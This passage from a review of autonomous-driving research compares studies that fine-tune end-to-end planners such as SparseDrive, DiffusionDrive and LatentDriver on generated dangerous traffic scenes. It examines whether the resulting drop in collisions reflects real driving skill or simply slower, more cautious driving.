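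The 2,000 runs also come from only 20 scenarios, so they provide far fewer than 2,000 independent observations. This makes UniAD's fall of 1.5 points too small to count as a gain. SparseDrive's result is more convincing because the planner improved against all three types of threat.

### Scenes aimed at one planner

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* separates training and test scenes more carefully, taking its training scenes only from the nuScenes training split. The study fine-tuned SparseDrive and the diffusion-based planner DiffusionDrive, repeating each run with three random seeds. Both planners had detected the other vehicle in about 96 percent of their NeuroNCAP collisions, so the study trained only the planning layers.

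Its method looks for attacks that a particular planner handles badly. Searching with the real planner would mean rendering new video for every candidate attack, at about 1.4 hours of graphics-processor time per scene. The study instead builds a cheap stand-in, or surrogate, for each planner:

1. Copy the planner's own planning layers and freeze them.
2. Train a small network that feeds these layers the exact positions of all road users in place of camera images.
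3. Adjust an attacking vehicle's steering and acceleration to bring it towards the path that the surrogate plans. The search keeps attacks with different timings and approach angles, so that it doesn't find the same weakness repeatedly.
4. Calculate an escape path for the ego vehicle. If no path clears the attacker by 4 metres after a one-second reaction delay, discard the scene.
5. Render the remaining scenes as video and fine-tune the real planner on them.

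Each planner trained on 50 such scenes mixed with ordinary driving. For comparison, other copies trained on 50 scenes of three other kinds. Recovery scenes put the ego vehicle slightly off course and add no attacker. Scripted scenes place stationary or oncoming vehicles on its route. Challenger-style scenes come from Challenger, a generator and benchmark in which another vehicle passes close to the ego vehicle's recorded path without hitting it. The table gives collision rates:

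| Training scenes | SparseDrive, NeuroNCAP | SparseDrive, Challenger | DiffusionDrive, NeuroNCAP | DiffusionDrive, Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.0% | 1.00% | 37.5% | 1.67% |
| Recovery | 23.8% | 0.94% | 34.7% | 0.86% |
| Scripted | 17.9% | 0.91% | 34.3% | 0.78% |
| Challenger-style | 19.1% | 0.87% | 38.8% | 0.63% |
| Aimed at the planner | 12.2% | 0.86% | 19.2% | 1.02% |

Training on Challenger-style scenes cut DiffusionDrive's collisions by 62 percent on Challenger but did not reduce them on NeuroNCAP. The same kind of scenes cut SparseDrive's NeuroNCAP collisions by about a third, so transfer depended on the planner as well as the data.

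Challenger is an open-loop test in which the recorded driver never reacts to the other vehicle. The Challenger-style training scenes use the recorded path as the correct answer, so they may teach a planner to continue without reacting, which is usually safe in Challenger but leads to collisions in NeuroNCAP. All the training scenes also come from the same video generator as Challenger's test scenes. The recovery scenes contain no attacker, but training on them cut DiffusionDrive's collisions by 49 percent on Challenger, compared with 7 percent on NeuroNCAP. Some of the improvement on Challenger may therefore come from the planner getting used to the generator's images.

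Performance in normal driving changed little after training on the targeted scenes. On nuScenes, SparseDrive's collision rate went from 0.094 to 0.088 percent and DiffusionDrive's from 0.079 to 0.071 percent. SparseDrive's average error rose from 0.609 to 0.668 metres, a much smaller loss than in CriticalScenes, and DiffusionDrive's rose by less than a centimetre.

#### Training on another planner's weaknesses

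Each planner was also trained on the scenes aimed at the other. SparseDrive's collision rate was then 15.7 percent, slightly worse than the 12.2 percent after training on its own scenes. The difference was much larger for DiffusionDrive, whose collision rate was 30.8 percent after training on SparseDrive's scenes and 19.2 percent after training on its own.

DiffusionDrive also had a rate of 30.8 percent with scripted scenes when their escape paths were calculated in the same way. (The 34.3 percent in the table comes from a different method of producing the correct answers.) For DiffusionDrive, scenes aimed at another planner were no better than simple scripted ones. This is a problem for developers who hope to reuse one set of hard scenes for every new model, but two planners are too few to show which result is typical.

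#### Two starting points for the same planner

Before any extra training, SparseDrive's result in NeuroNCAP was 28.0 percent in this study but 52.7 percent in CriticalScenes. After the CriticalScenes training, it was 28.2 percent, close to the starting figure in this study. Neither paper explains why the starting figures differ.

The two studies disagree about how often SparseDrive hit stationary vehicles. Its starting score against them in the surrogate study was 4.935 out of five. Each collision costs at least one point, so it hit them in at most 6.5 percent of runs, compared with 56.3 percent in CriticalScenes. The fall in stationary collisions accounts for half of the overall improvement in CriticalScenes, so part of that improvement may have come from fixing a weakness specific to how Theocharous and colleagues ran the planner.

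The surrogate study is also relevant to their explanation for SparseDrive's success, because training SparseDrive's existing planning layers reduced its collisions by 56 percent without new anchors. A larger manoeuvre vocabulary may still help, but SparseDrive evidently doesn't need one to learn from dangerous scenes.

Neither study tested its planners on a new type of hazard. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) applied a post-training method to the camera-based planner SimLingo and tested it on Fail2Drive's unfamiliar scenarios. The combined score rose by 30 points on scenarios that required new behaviour but fell by 6 points on the benchmark's "Robustness" scenarios. The paper's tentative explanation for the drop is that the planner had become too cautious around oddly placed construction objects.

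### Failures found in real driving

In *World Engine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from a planner's failures on recorded drives, rather than inventing dangerous encounters as CriticalScenes and the surrogate study do. They run the planner through the recordings in a simple simulator and keep the scenes where it collides or leaves the road. They rebuild these scenes in 3D and use a traffic model to generate variations, such as a more aggressive cut-in. They then train the planner by reinforcement learning, penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

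They first tested this on four-second scenes from nuPlan's test split in which baseline planners were likely to fail. The share of scenes without a collision or road departure rose from 73.66 to 88.89 percent. Choosing scenes for likely failure can exaggerate such a gain, as with Test14-hard. But planners retrained on ordinary recordings, or on the unaltered recordings of rare events, did no better than the original on the same scenes, so the selection alone doesn't explain the rise. The test scenes were new but ran in the same simulator used for training.

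The second test used Huawei's driving system, with a base model trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving. Li and colleagues ran it on the car's own computer with simulated sensor data. After the extra training, collisions fell by 45.5 percent in 643 cut-in scenarios. The project page presents this figure as the reduction in collisions, but the other reductions were smaller. Collisions fell by 15.8 percent with pedestrians and cyclists and by 24.1 percent at intersections. In 10,986 common scenarios, collisions fell by 13.2 percent with moving objects and by 20.0 percent with static ones. The planner improved about as much in common scenarios as it did with pedestrians and cyclists, much as MTR did in the SafeShift experiment.

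*World Engine* rebuilds scenarios from a fleet's recordings, so it can find only the kinds of failure that already occur in them.

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used human drivers' interventions to identify critical scenarios. They collected 11,162 cases in which a driver took over from an automated system in Chongqing, Beijing or Shanghai. Drivers often take over too late or unnecessarily, so copying them exactly could teach bad habits. Ren and colleagues therefore shifted the drivers' corrections earlier by up to 2.5 seconds, added variations of the planner's own paths, and trained a scoring network to choose among them.

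The test used 587 scenes rebuilt from other takeovers. The success rate was 70.87 percent for the original planner, 75.30 percent after simple imitation of the drivers and 81.60 percent with the full method. Success on unprotected left turns, where oncoming traffic has priority, rose from 42.55 to 72.34 percent. Each test scene comes from a moment when a driver distrusted the deployed planner, so any changed planner has some advantage over it. That advantage doesn't affect the comparison with simple imitation, which the full method still beat by 6.3 percentage points. The training and test scenes both come from human takeovers, so this is a same-scheme test, although the scheme reflects drivers' judgement in real traffic.

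### Evidence from the road

Li and colleagues also drove their planners in Shanghai in an AITO M9, a production car. They covered one route of about 65 km twice in daylight and another of about 70 km once at night. The retrained planner completed the roughly 200 km without a safety driver stepping in. The original needed one intervention, when it tried to accelerate after another car had begun to merge into its lane. The retrained planner slowed down smoothly in a similar but separate cut-in.

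This is the most direct evidence here that training on generated hazards carries over to real roads, but it is very weak. If the two planners were equally safe, a single intervention would occur with the original planner half the time. Zero interventions in 200 km is also compatible with a true rate as high as one every 67 km, at 95 percent confidence. If the original planner needs one intervention every 200 km, an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of that rate would require driving about 9,000 km with each planner.

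The test routes may not have been new to the planner either. Li and colleagues say they could not check all 80,000 hours of training data for drives on the same roads. They argue that the cut-ins themselves can't have been in the data, since traffic never repeats exactly, but the planner may still have learned the roads and their usual traffic from training.

Other developers have published less. In *RAD-2*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a network that chooses among a planner's proposed paths. They report 56 percent fewer collisions in simulation than strong diffusion-based planners, and improved "perceived safety" in a real vehicle. Perceived safety can't be compared with a collision rate, because a smoother planner might feel safer without avoiding more crashes.

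*EponaX* (2026), by a team at the driving-technology company Horizon Robotics, describes a camera-based planner that drove about 240 km in Shanghai and needed three to five safety-related interventions per 100 km. The test did not measure the effect of training on hard scenarios, but its intervention rate helps estimate how much driving such a test would need. At four interventions per 100 km, detecting a halving of that rate would take about 1,100 km with each version of the planner. Safer planners would need longer tests because interventions would be rarer.

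## Skill or general caution: what the extra training teaches

A planner can collide less often when it faces new hazards because it handles them better, for example by responding sooner to a cut-in, or because it drives more slowly and leaves larger gaps everywhere. Both skill and caution can transfer, but caution may transfer better because a larger gap helps regardless of how the scenario generator creates hazards.

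A longer following distance can make a crash much easier to avoid without any new driving skill. The tailgater from earlier, half a second behind a braking car, had to brake at about 8.6 m/s² to avoid a crash. With a headway of 1.5 seconds and the same reaction time, that driver would need only about 4.6 m/s².

Some of the gains described earlier came with losses elsewhere. MTR's displacement errors grew after the SafeShift remediation, and CAT-trained drivers left the road more often in SEAL's tests. Only a few studies have tried to measure how much of a gain comes from caution.

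### Same attacks, longer headway

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. They fine-tuned Diffusion Planner, which plans from the positions and speeds of other road users rather than from camera images. One ninth of the training samples came from generated scenarios and the rest from the planner's original nuPlan data.

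Zeng and colleagues' generator first alters another vehicle's path so that that vehicle cuts in or brakes in front of an ego vehicle that doesn't react. The generator then calculates a safe response for the ego vehicle, which can start only after the attack becomes visible. The planner learns by imitating this response, so the researchers could keep the attacks the same and change only the response it learned.

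In the default responses, the smallest headway in a scene was typically 0.84 seconds. A second version required a headway of 1.5 seconds from shortly after the attack became visible. A rival generator, used for comparison, adjusts both vehicles at once to satisfy a hand-written mix of goals. Its target headway is normally 1 second throughout the scene, but it was also tested with a target of 1.5 seconds.

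They tested each planner on four sets of scenes:

- 616 critical scenarios from their own generator.
- 640 critical scenarios from a retuned version of the rival.
- 559 "benign twins", the scenes behind the critical scenarios before any editing.
- 60 ordinary nuPlan recordings.

A failure is a collision that was the planner's fault or a departure from the drivable area. Progress is the distance travelled as a share of the recorded driver's distance, and the table gives the change from the planner trained on nuPlan data alone. All figures are averages over three training runs.

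| Added training scenarios | Typical headway | Failures, own generator | Failures, rival generator | Failures, twins | Change in progress, twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.8% | 55.3% | 5.4% | – |
| Unedited scenes | – | 40.5% | 57.7% | 4.9% | +0.013 |
| Default | 0.84 s | 34.0% | 53.4% | 3.3% | −0.011 |
| 1.5 s headway | 1.51 s | 26.7% | 46.5% | 1.8% | −0.037 |
| 1.5 s headway, harder braking | 1.41 s | 24.2% | 43.1% | 1.8% | −0.042 |
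| Rival, retuned | 0.91 s | 29.8% | 50.5% | 1.8% | −0.031 |
| Rival, 1 s headway | 1.25 s | 28.2% | 47.4% | 2.5% | −0.026 |
| Rival, 1.5 s headway | 1.63 s | 21.7% | 42.5% | 1.6% | −0.045 |

Training on the default scenarios lowered failures by 2.8 percentage points on the generator's own tests and 1.9 points on the rival generator's. Even these small gains may be overstated, because Zeng and colleagues kept only critical scenarios in which the published planner or the one trained on nuPlan data alone had failed or come within 4.6 metres of the attacker. They acknowledge that this biases the test against the nuPlan-only planner. The planner trained on unedited scenes played no part in the selection, and the one trained on the default scenarios beat it by 6.5 points, so the attacks and responses do seem to have taught something useful.

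Lengthening the headway had a much larger effect. With the same attacks, it lowered failures by a further 7.3 points on the generator's own tests and 6.9 points on the rival's. Raising the rival's headway from 1 to 1.5 seconds lowered failures by 6.5 and 4.9 points. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the headway in the demonstrated response, rather than the generator, determines the size of the gain. Results on the rival's test scenarios support this conclusion. A planner trained on the retuned rival, which had produced those scenarios, failed in 50.5 percent of them, while the planner trained on the other generator's attacks with a 1.5-second headway failed in 46.5 percent.

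Lost progress is a better guide to failure rates than headway. The default scenarios and those from the retuned rival had similar headways, 0.84 and 0.91 seconds, but the planners trained on them had failure rates of 34.0 and 29.8 percent on the first test set. Across all ten planners, including two omitted from the table, progress on the twins and failures on the first test set have a correlation of 0.99. Each 1 percent less distance driven went with a failure rate about 3 percentage points lower. The planners that got worse also fit the pattern, because they drove further than the one trained on nuPlan data alone.

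General caution would produce this correlation, which is calculated from the published averages. If the training scenarios had taught very different amounts of skill, the correlation with distance travelled would probably be weaker.

However, the planners did more than drive slowly all the time. Those trained on the rival's scenarios planned speeds only 0.13 to 0.17 m/s lower before the attack, which over five seconds leaves a car less than a metre further back. They probably also responded differently once another vehicle moved in front of them. The 1.5-second demonstrations included extra distance only after an attack had begun, yet the planner trained on them also made less progress on the twins, where there was no attack. It seems to have applied what it learned about attacks to ordinary traffic as well.

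That lesson also made the planners safer in ordinary traffic. On the benign twins, the planners trained with a 1.5-second headway failed in 1.6 to 1.8 percent of scenes, while the planner trained on nuPlan data alone failed in 5.4 percent. They didn't brake hard any more often. A 3.7 percent loss in distance would add about a minute to a half-hour trip if it applied to the whole trip, and many passengers would accept that for a large reduction in crashes. On the 60 nuPlan recordings, progress stayed within 0.01 and the failure rate didn't change, although a small effect could easily go undetected in so few recordings.

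The training experiment covered only cut-ins and braking lead vehicles on highways, where keeping more distance is nearly always the right response. The demonstrated responses also had to keep the car in its lane, so the training could not have taught the planner to steer around a hazard.

### A slowed-down car as the control

One way to separate skill from slowness is to slow the original planner until it covers the same distance as the retrained one. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *OnCue* with hazards that emerge from behind other traffic, such as a cyclist riding out between queuing cars. They fine-tuned LatentDriver, a learned planner, on a mixture of recorded driving and demonstrations of safe responses. They also trained a control version for just as long on recorded driving alone.

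In the 484 held-out tests where a safe response was still possible after the hazard came into view, the planner trained on the demonstrations collided 23.7 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for the control. But it also travelled less far across all 644 tests. With the hazard removed, it averaged 58.4 metres in eight seconds, compared with 71.1 metres for the control.

Ma and colleagues then shortened every movement of the control by the same factor until it covered the same distance. Slowing the control this way produced 57 percent of the reduction in collisions. The other 43 percent, or 23.5 percentage points, is evidence that the extra training taught something more than uniform slowness.

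They also looked at about 115 tests in which the planner trained on demonstrations travelled at least as far as the control when the hazard was absent. In those tests, it collided in 42.0 percent of runs and the control in 77.1 percent, a difference of 35.1 points. A weakness of this check is that the selection of tests depended on the retrained planner's behaviour. Still, both checks indicate that slowness explains a large part of the gain but not all of it.

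A planner can also be cautious selectively. One that slowed beside every parked van would beat a uniformly slow one at the same average speed, even if it recognised emerging pedestrians no sooner. Whether to call that caution or skill depends partly on how the terms are defined. Good human drivers do it, and it adds less travel time than driving slowly on an empty road.

The collision rate also makes the retrained planner look more capable than it was. Some hazards started moving only when the ego vehicle reached a certain position and speed, so a hesitant planner could avoid them by never meeting those conditions. The retrained planner either never triggered the hazard or arrived late in 28.6 percent of runs, compared with 11.1 percent for the control. Ma and colleagues also counted safe responses, in which the planner met the hazard on time and got past it without hitting anyone or leaving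 the road. The retrained planner responded safely in 37.8 percent of runs and the control in 6.5 percent. Overall, the retrained planner avoided the hazard in about three quarters of runs, but only about half of those were safe responses.

Part of the hesitation was unnecessary. Some of the demonstrations made the obstacles transparent, so the planner could respond to the hazard before it would normally have come into view. Training without these demonstrations restored 6.7 of the 12.7 metres of lost distance and kept all but 3.2 of the 54.8 points of collision reduction. In Zeng and colleagues' results, by contrast, nearly every gain in safety came with a matching loss of progress.

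The gain also transferred to hazards from five other generators. On 1,679 vehicle hazards made with CAT, KING, GOOSE, SEAL and SAGE, LatentDriver's collision rate fell by 45.9 points, slightly more than the 43.0 points on a sample of OnCue's own vehicle hazards. However, all five generators had to start from OnCue's hidden starting positions, which made the tests less independent than if each generator had chosen its own.

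Ma and colleagues also left one type of hazard at a time out of the demonstrations. Collisions with pedestrians still fell by 52.2 points when pedestrians were left out, and collisions with cyclists fell by 54.3 points when cyclists were left out. Collisions with vehicles fell by 24.2 points when vehicles were left out, about half the reduction when they were included. These are some of the clearest published gains on new hazard types, but they compare the retrained planner with the original control, not the slowed one, so they include any part that came from driving slower.

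### Practice at not braking

A planner trained only on emergencies may learn to brake for anything unusual. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this when they trained ReCogDrive, a camera-based planner, to brake for objects in its path. They inserted pedestrians and cars into the planner's path in real NAVSIM images and calculated how it should have braked. They also placed the same objects beside the path and kept the recorded driving as the correct answer. Dangerous, harmless and unedited scenes each made up a third of the training.

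The main measure compares two plans from the same planner, one made with the object in the image and one made without it. It scores both plans as if the object were there and takes the difference in how often they are safe. A planner that crawled everywhere would be equally safe in both cases and score zero, so general caution mostly cancels out.

Before the extra training, ReCogDrive's plans were safe 0.5 percentage points more often when it could see the added object than when it could not. After the training, the difference was 41.4 points. The planner's progress score on ordinary scenes fell only slightly, from 80.6 to 79.3, and it planned a path at least 20 percent shorter in only 0.9 percent of the scenes without an added object. These results are good evidence that the planner had learned when to brake.

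The planner also braked for animals, which were absent from its training. For these, the difference was 28.1 points, compared with 0.1 before the extra training. In another test, Theodoridis and colleagues changed the speed information but not the images, so that the planner appeared to be closing fast on a nearly stationary vehicle. It produced safe plans in 54.2 percent of these scenes, compared with 6.8 percent before the extra training. The planner can't have been reacting to signs of image editing in this test.

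These tests are open-loop and score a single four-second plan. The demonstrations also kept to the recorded path and changed only the speed. No version was trained only on the dangerous scenes, so it is hard to say how much the harmless ones helped.

A large change of plan is not necessarily a good one. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark that also compares scenes with and without an inserted hazard, measures the size of the change separately from whether the new plan avoids the hazard. Some test scenes may also require no reaction. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes 38 simulated scenes where another car suddenly stops. In 11, the planner's original path already cleared the stopped car, and in three more the planner never reached it. Only the other 24 tested whether it braked when it had to. In those scenes, it slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the car in 13.

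### How scoring can hide or exaggerate caution

Collisions can fall because a car gets stuck before it reaches the danger. *SAFER* (2026) reports that retraining a driving system on data from its own drives reduced collisions with pedestrians from 8.8 to 5.5 per 100 km and collisions with vehicles from 20.6 to 16.0. But the car became blocked in 11.0 percent of episodes, up from 6.6 percent, and completed slightly less of each route. Its overall driving score, which counts both safety and route completion, did not improve significantly.

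Removing the reward for progress can have a similar effect. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, a 2026 paper on correcting planners' paths as they drive, doing so lowered the average speed from 2.43 to 1.64 m/s and the number of completed routes from 22 to 15. Collisions also fell, but the paper notes that stalled cars may never have reached the places where conflicts occur.

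Tests that replay recorded traffic can have the opposite bias and make caution look worse than it is, because the recorded cars can't brake when the ego vehicle ahead of them slows. Ma and colleagues tested LatentDriver in 148 recorded encounters with no inserted hazard. Contact with the other road user rose from 3.4 percent for the control to 23.4 percent after training on the demonstrations, mostly because vehicles hit it from behind. When they let those vehicles brake with almost no delay, the rate fell to 4.1 percent.

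Some of the danger from behind was real, though. Ma and colleagues trained a second planner, PlanT, in the same way and gave the followers a one-second delay. PlanT had contact in 11.3 percent of the encounters, compared with 1.4 percent for its own control. It often slowed more sharply than the followers' braking limit of 3.4 m/s².

Counting only collisions that are the planner's fault removes most of the replay problem, because the following driver usually gets the blame in a rear-end crash. But it can hide the risk created by needless stops. Zeng and colleagues counted failures this way, so their results may understate the risks of caution. Rear-end crashes in replay don't always follow sudden braking by the planner. In *AETHER* (2026), a simulator that reconstructs real scenes, 98 percent of the vehicle collisions that were not the planner's fault under replay were rear-end crashes. The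 planner had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the previous two seconds in only 6 percent of cases.

Comfort scores can reward a car for standing still. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between the comfort score on Bench2Drive and the time that planners spend stationary. A more useful measure is the false positive braking rate in *HABIT* (2025), a pedestrian benchmark, which is the share of braking events in which no pedestrian crossed.

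Training against attacks doesn't always make a driver slower. In unaltered Waymo traffic, the driver that Nie and colleagues trained with SAGE averaged a speed of 9.27 and completed 77 percent of its route, compared with 7.21 and 67 percent for a driver trained with CAT. Its crash rate was also slightly lower, at 0.16 compared with 0.18. Greater caution therefore can't explain SAGE's advantage over CAT, but the comparison doesn't show how either driver differed from one trained without attacks.

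The training reward may matter as much as the attacks. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) describes a camera-based planner that stayed conservative when its reward covered only safety. When the reward also included progress, the planner quickly learned to drive aggressively, because progress was the easiest part of the reward to improve. The paper's remedy is to train for progress first and then for safety.

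### Hazards that braking can't resolve

The clearest way to rule out caution as the explanation is to test hazards where slowing down doesn't help. At an intersection, slowing down can cause the crash. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s is 5 metres from the path of another car, which will arrive in one second. The first car must travel 12 metres to clear that path. If it keeps its speed, it does so in 0.8 seconds. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it travels only 11 metres in that second, so its rear end is still in the way when the other car arrives.

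Ma and colleagues saw something similar when they varied how early a hidden cyclist became visible. In 29 situations, the original LatentDriver avoided the cyclist when it had one second of warning but hit the cyclist when it had three. In the one-second tests, LatentDriver was typically about a second ahead of the reference vehicle used to time the encounter, so it had probably passed before the cyclist arrived. A planner trained to hesitate might have hit the cyclist in those tests too.

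At higher speeds, steering can be the better escape. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, a 2025 study of how human drivers avoid crashes, notes that braking is generally more feasible at low speeds and steering at high speeds. The distance needed to stop grows with the square of speed, while the distance needed to move sideways grows only in proportion to it. Moving over by 2 metres at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds. At 10 m/s, a car covers 9 metres in that time but can stop in about 6 by braking at 8 m/s². At 25 m/s, it covers about 22 metres while moving over but needs 39 to stop. (These figures leave out reaction time and the time needed to straighten up.)

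Diffusion Planner, which Zeng and colleagues retrained, seems to rely on braking. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested it and a modified version in generated scenarios with cut-ins, braking lead vehicles and intersection conflicts. Neither planner tried to steer around the other vehicle in the cut-in or braking scenarios, and both struggled at intersections, where braking could not resolve an imminent crossing conflict. The main test used only 25 hand-picked scenes, so it shows a tendency rather than a reliable failure rate.

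Zeng and colleagues' tests of the planner before fine-tuning are consistent with this. It failed 50 percentage points more often in scenarios where another vehicle turned across its path than in the same scenes without the attack. The increase was 20 points for crossing pedestrians and cyclists but only 2 points for cut-ins. These figures are rough because there were only four turning and 11 crossing scenarios, but they suggest that the planner was weakest in situations the highway fine-tuning did not cover.

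The frontal threats in NeuroNCAP already test this, because a planner has to steer to avoid them. SparseDrive hit fewer oncoming vehicles after the CriticalScenes training, which braking alone can't explain, so it must have become better at steering out of the way. UniAD, trained on the same scenarios, showed no such improvement.
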